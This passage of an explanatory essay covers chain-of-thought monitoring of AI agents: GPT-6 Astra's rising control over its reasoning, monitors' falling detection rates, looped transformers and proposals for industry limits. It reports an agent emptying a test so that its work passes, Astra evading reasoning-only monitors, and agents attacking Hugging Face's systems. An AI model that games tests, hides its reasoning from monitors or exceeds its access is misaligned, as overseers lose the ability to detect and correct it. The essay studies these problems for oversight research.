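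$$s_t = \sum_k c_k w_{k,t} + u_t,$$

where $c_k$ is the strength of named concept $k$, $w_{k,t}$ is how much that concept favours the token, and $u_t$ is the contribution of everything without a name.

Suppose the leap-year agent is about to write the line that empties the test. The concept "software testing" adds 0.4 to the score, "calendar dates" adds 0.1, and the unnamed part adds 2.5. Both named concepts look innocent, and setting them to zero removes only a sixth of the total. The developer can at least see that most of the score is unexplained. The survey describes a design that trains the unnamed path to contain no information about the named concepts. This stops named concepts from also acting through the unnamed path, but it can't stop a shortcut that nobody has named. Named concepts can also leak extra information through small changes in their strengths. If "calendar dates" were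 slightly stronger whenever a test could be emptied, later computation could use the difference without the label changing.

*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release, raises another objection. It describes the design as an ordinary network with something like a sparse autoencoder just before the output, trained to agree with labels. If so, the concepts could look right without having caused the model's decisions. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* provides evidence against this for some concepts by showing that text changes when the company adds or suppresses a subject. But control over a text's subject is weak evidence about motives. If the post is right about the layer's position, the agent could choose to cheat in earlier layers and reach the named concepts only when it is ready to write the code.

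Someone must therefore have put a concept for the shortcut on the list, and training must have made the model use it. A frontier developer would also have to build the layer into a new model and label its data, which might be acceptable if Guide Labs is right that performance hardly suffers. However, the company describes Steerling-8B as a base model, not trained to follow instructions. It has published no test of whether the concepts keep their meaning under reinforcement learning with a faulty reward. In such training, the shortcut could move to the unnamed path without lowering the reward.

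## GPT-6 Astra and models that need less written reasoning

The readable networks built so far are small, expensive or untested under a faulty reward, so developers of the most capable models still depend mainly on reading the chain of thought. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there.

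### Why a model's limits help its monitors

A monitor that reads the chain of thought is useful partly because models are bad at solving hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argued in their position paper that a long calculation in a transformer has to pass through the text at some point. The more a model can work out between one token and the next, the less of its work a monitor can read.

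The other is chain-of-thought controllability, or how often a model can follow an instruction about the form or content of its chain of thought. If a model can't avoid using a particular word in its reasoning, it will probably also struggle to leave out a plan.

The leap-year agent could always delete the contents of a test without writing out any reasoning, but it would probably need to write out a plan to search the project for a copy of the finished fix. Reading the agent's reasoning offers less protection if the agent can plan that search without writing, or if it can choose what to leave out of the text.

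### The CoT-Control test

In March 2026 OpenAI and researchers at several universities published CoT-Control, which measures controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes over 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning. For example, a model might have to solve a science problem while reasoning entirely in lower case, avoiding certain relevant words, or adding a given word to every sentence. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

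None of the 13 models did well, and most scored below 10%. OpenAI gives a range of 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models, whereas The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a high of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists that model among the 13, but OpenAI may not have counted it as current because it was about a year old by then.

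The models generally understood the instructions. According to The Decoder, they succeeded in 38% to 69% of cases when the instruction applied to their final output instead of their reasoning. When GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning, it used the word several times, noticed the mistake, and then used it four more times.

Larger open models had somewhat more control than small ones, though the effect tapered off. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced control. In one model with 7 billion weights, the score fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points. Since developers were using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer, these trends suggested that controllability might stay low.

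OpenAI acknowledges that the test is limited because it measures obedience to harmless instructions. A model with a bad goal of its own might be better or worse at controlling its reasoning than its score suggests. OpenAI therefore treats the score as an early warning and decided to publish it for each new frontier model. The first was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which controlled only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters.

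### How Astra's reasoning changed

By September the score had risen sharply. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these results for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI compared chains of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. Astra also needs fewer tokens for the same work. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the table therefore understates the practical difference. Tomek Korbak, who worked on both the March study and Astra, reported that Astra's controllability had increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the March study had found.

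Greater control over reasoning does not seem to help a monitor, since Astra apparently could not make its reasoning easier to monitor when OpenAI prompted it to. The score is also not a direct measure of danger. In some trials of a study OpenAI published in November 2026, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

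OpenAI also measured monitorability as the share of misbehaviour that its monitors caught. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as reporting a "substantial decrease" when the monitor relied on the chain of thought. Even a monitor given both the reasoning and the actions did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Monitors given only the actions did better on Astra than on earlier models, so the decrease came from the reasoning.

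Astra is hard to monitor partly because it writes less. When it writes at length, its reasoning still gives a monitor enough information, and on some tests monitorability stayed almost perfect. *Astra is hard to monitor* finds that monitorability fell mostly in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as tests of destructive actions or health questions. But it adds that the results also depend on whether a task requires written reasoning, so the pattern is only weak evidence that the model is hiding anything.

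When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could sometimes evade monitors that read only its reasoning, while monitors that also saw its actions did better. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning that a hard task requires, and concluded that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But a more capable model can do more with little reasoning, so this conclusion is less reassuring than it would have been a year earlier. *Astra is hard to monitor* also objects that a model may write openly about the harmless parts of a long job, so it can benefit from written reasoning without revealing the job's purpose.

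OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Better behaviour could explain the drop, but so could reasoning that reveals less, and *Astra is hard to monitor* raises this objection to several of OpenAI's results. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider that absence alongside the limits of monitoring.

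### Hard problems without any writing

In Astra's system card, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how hard a mathematics problem GPT models can solve with no chain of thought. AISI expressed the difficulty as a time horizon, as METR does for coding tasks. Astra's was about 30 minutes, by far the longest of the GPT models tested. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives 5 to 9 minutes as the horizon predicted from Astra's general ability alone.

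The estimate may be too high. AISI warned that Astra's training data may have been contaminated with the test problems or very similar ones. A model that remembers an answer needs no written reasoning, so contamination would look the same as the ability AISI wanted to measure. AISI also had little time and could not complete its tests of how well monitors would work on Astra as an agent.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if Fable 5.1 solved 10% of a set of problems, Astra would solve about 49%, and if Fable 5.1 solved half, Astra would solve about 90%. The test result makes it less likely that contamination explains the whole jump,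 unless Astra had seen those problems too. Outsiders will find it hard to investigate further because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off.

### Recurrent depth

Shortly before Astra's release, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model used a technique known as recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer runs each of its layers once and then writes a token. A model with recurrent depth runs some of the layers several times first, so the output of a later layer becomes the input of an earlier one without passing through text. If a model has $L$ layers and runs $k$ of them $r$ times, the number of layers in sequence is

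$$D = (L - k) + rk.$$

Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them four times and the other 40 once. Then $D = 40 + 4 \times 20 = 120$. The model computes as many steps in a row as one with 120 layers but stores the weights of only 60. According to Understanding AI, a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, while needing less memory and so costing less to run.

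Suppose a calculation takes 6,000 layers in sequence. A model with 60 layers would have to spread it over at least 100 tokens. The looped model could do it in 50. If it ran the 20 layers 100 times instead of four, $D$ would be 2,040 and three tokens would be enough. Real layers are not interchangeable units of reasoning, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that the danger depends on how many times the layers repeat. A few repeats would shorten the chain of thought somewhat, but a hundred could make it almost unnecessary.

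The first reactions assumed something closer to the second case. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, although he noted that the looping seemed limited. He worried most that OpenAI would extend the looping until the model reasoned almost entirely in its activations, which some researchers call "neuralese". Within hours, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

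If GPT-4 had 60 layers, the invented model above would be right at that limit. Pachocki gave a ratio but no number of layers, and outsiders have to take it on trust. His statement still changed some minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, had called the report very bad if true, but afterward described the change as minor. He still urged companies to go no further until methods for interpreting networks are much better. Another researcher, who posts as xuan, had argued from the start that modest looping resembles adding more layers, which developers have done for years. That seems right about Astra if Pachocki's figure is accurate, but it offers no assurance about later models.

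### The dispute over causes

OpenAI attributed the decline mainly to Astra's greater intelligence, and denied that direct training on the chain of thought or the change in architecture was a major cause. In an essay, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki named several factors: models have become better at solving problems without written reasoning and at reasoning about their own reasoning, and their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning.

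*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that ability explains a large part of the decline, but not all of it. The jump is well above the earlier trend, and the post's author knows of nobody who predicted it. Reinforcement learning lowered controllability in the March study but raised it in Astra, which suggests that something about the training had changed. Possible explanations include recurrent depth, accidental grading of the reasoning (as happened at Anthropic), and training data that now contains many discussions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought.

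These arguments show that OpenAI's explanation is incomplete, but not what is missing from it. A trend drawn through a few models is also a weak basis for judging how much of a jump needs a special explanation. A better test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they use looping, and compare how much each writes on problems both can solve. Only a developer could do this at Astra's scale.

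OpenAI's November study of changes in training from GPT-5 to Astra brought the company's position somewhat closer to that of its critics. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI linked the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation, as well as to the models' growing ability. The magazine does not report how much each factor contributed, so the study may still be consistent with OpenAI's earlier claim that recurrent depth had only a small effect.

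If ability alone makes reasoning less revealing, every company that builds a more capable model will have the same problem, and *Astra is hard to monitor* calls this the worst case. If the cause is instead a choice of architecture or training method, a company can reverse it, though the model may then perform worse.

AISI's later findings suggest that the problem has continued. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2 December 2026) tracks the properties that make models monitorable, using AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. AISI found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than it had expected. It had already warned of such a decline in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), which drew on 25 interviews with experts at AI companies and elsewhere. AISI's evidence carries particular weight because, unlike OpenAI,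 AISI does not sell models.

### What investigators would have lost

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved and why. Greenblatt, who took part, says the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chain of thought and still found the behaviour of so many agents hard to understand. Parv Mahajan, another investigator, called the readable reasoning extremely useful. Alex Mallen doubted that, without it, the investigators could have uncovered half of what they did.

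These judgements come from people who favour preserving written reasoning, and nobody has repeated the investigation without it to see what would be missing. But they are plausible, because a log of commands is much less informative than written reasoning about what an agent was trying to achieve. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), however, concludes that the incident exposed how poorly people understand chains of thought even when they have them.

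Investigators also have more time than a monitor that must stop an action before it does harm. They can compare many agents' records and notice contradictions between them. If agents write down less of their reasoning, both monitoring and investigation become harder, and later analysis can't recover reasoning that was never written.

### Paying for longer reasoning

A developer can keep more of the work in writing by using a less capable model and letting it reason for longer. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. They also found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly and performed equally well, though the smaller model used more computation overall.

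If the small model cost a quarter as much per token as the large one but wrote six times as many tokens, each answer would cost 1.5 times as much and take longer to arrive. A company might accept this for an agent with access to its most sensitive systems. The added cost and delay would be much harder to justify for a chatbot that handles millions of requests, as Inc. Russia points out. Recurrent depth, by contrast, offers more ability with less memory and fewer written tokens.

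Guan and colleagues also improved monitoring without changing the agent. Giving a weak monitor more time to reason helped it judge a stronger agent, especially when it could read the agent's chain of thought. It also helped to ask the agent follow-up questions and show the monitor the agent's reasoning behind its replies. This work predates Astra. The follow-up method depends on the agent producing informative reasoning when it replies, so it would work less well on a model that can answer without written reasoning or control what it writes.

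### Proposals for shared limits

A company that restricts its own models in this way could lose customers to one that doesn't. Pachocki said he wanted to avoid a "race into unmonitorability", and several of his colleagues called for a commitment from all the leading companies. Korbak wanted the companies to promise never to train an unmonitorable frontier model. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, proposed shared bounds on monitorability, arguing that no company should want a very capable model that could do serious damage undetected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had proposed separating a model's reasoner from its writer, agreed but thought such a standard would need careful technical definitions as well as political will.

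Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) proposes some of those definitions. Under the proposal, companies would report their models' "opaque serial depth", a measure that researchers at Google DeepMind had suggested. This is roughly how much computation a model can do in sequence without writing any readable text. For the invented looped model, it would be about 120 layers per token, the same as for an ordinary model with 120 layers. A limit on opaque serial depth would therefore target the problem better than a ban on looping, which a developer could get around by stacking more layers.

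Redwood Research wants the reports to cover internal models that are at least as capable as the best public ones were six months earlier. This would reveal a risky design while it is still easy to abandon. Outside evaluators could check the figures by interviewing employees, and employees would have a way to report false claims, so a company would not have to hand over the design. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, and let outside experts run their own tests.

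Redwood Research acknowledges that depth is an incomplete measure. Several agents could pass activations to each other instead of text, which nobody could read, and the total depth might increase only slightly. The proposal therefore also compares a new design's improvement to a model's results without written reasoning with its improvement to the model's results overall. A disproportionate gain without written reasoning would be a warning sign, whatever its cause. Astra's mathematics results would probably have met that criterion, unless contamination inflated them.

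One objection is that these reports would reveal commercial secrets. Redwood Research concedes this but considers the public interest more important. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that a fixed limit could rule out a method such as process supervision. Such a method might make models safer even if it required training on the chain of thought, and might be worth some loss of monitorability. This objection is reasonable when a developer has evidence that the method works, but it does not justify losing monitorability for the sake of speed or lower costs.

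Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, objected to settling such questions through public alarm. He thought people had made neuralese a taboo and panicked at anything that resembled it, with almost no facts to go on. He wanted legislation requiring independent audits or technical assessments of AI companies. Pachocki likewise favours mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors or public bodies. *Astra is hard to monitor* agrees that this would be best but doubts that governments will act in time, and calls for companies to make voluntary commitments first.

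OpenAI's commitment is vague. In Astra's system card, it promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it did not state the limit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company now measures monitorability during training as well as before deployment, and monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools. It also reports that OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. These precautions are substantial, but outsiders still cannot tell from them how much further monitorability would have to fall before OpenAI stopped.

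That became harder to take on trust around the start of October, when OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had been pressing for industry-wide commitments. Korbak said he believed he was dismissed for his warnings about monitorability. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Understanding AI notes that employees have no easy way to establish who is right. In an open letter, the three argued that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they should not proceed with developments that reduce it further. This rule would be stricter than OpenAI's because it would forbid any new loss of monitorability, even from a more efficient design whose model behaved well in every test.
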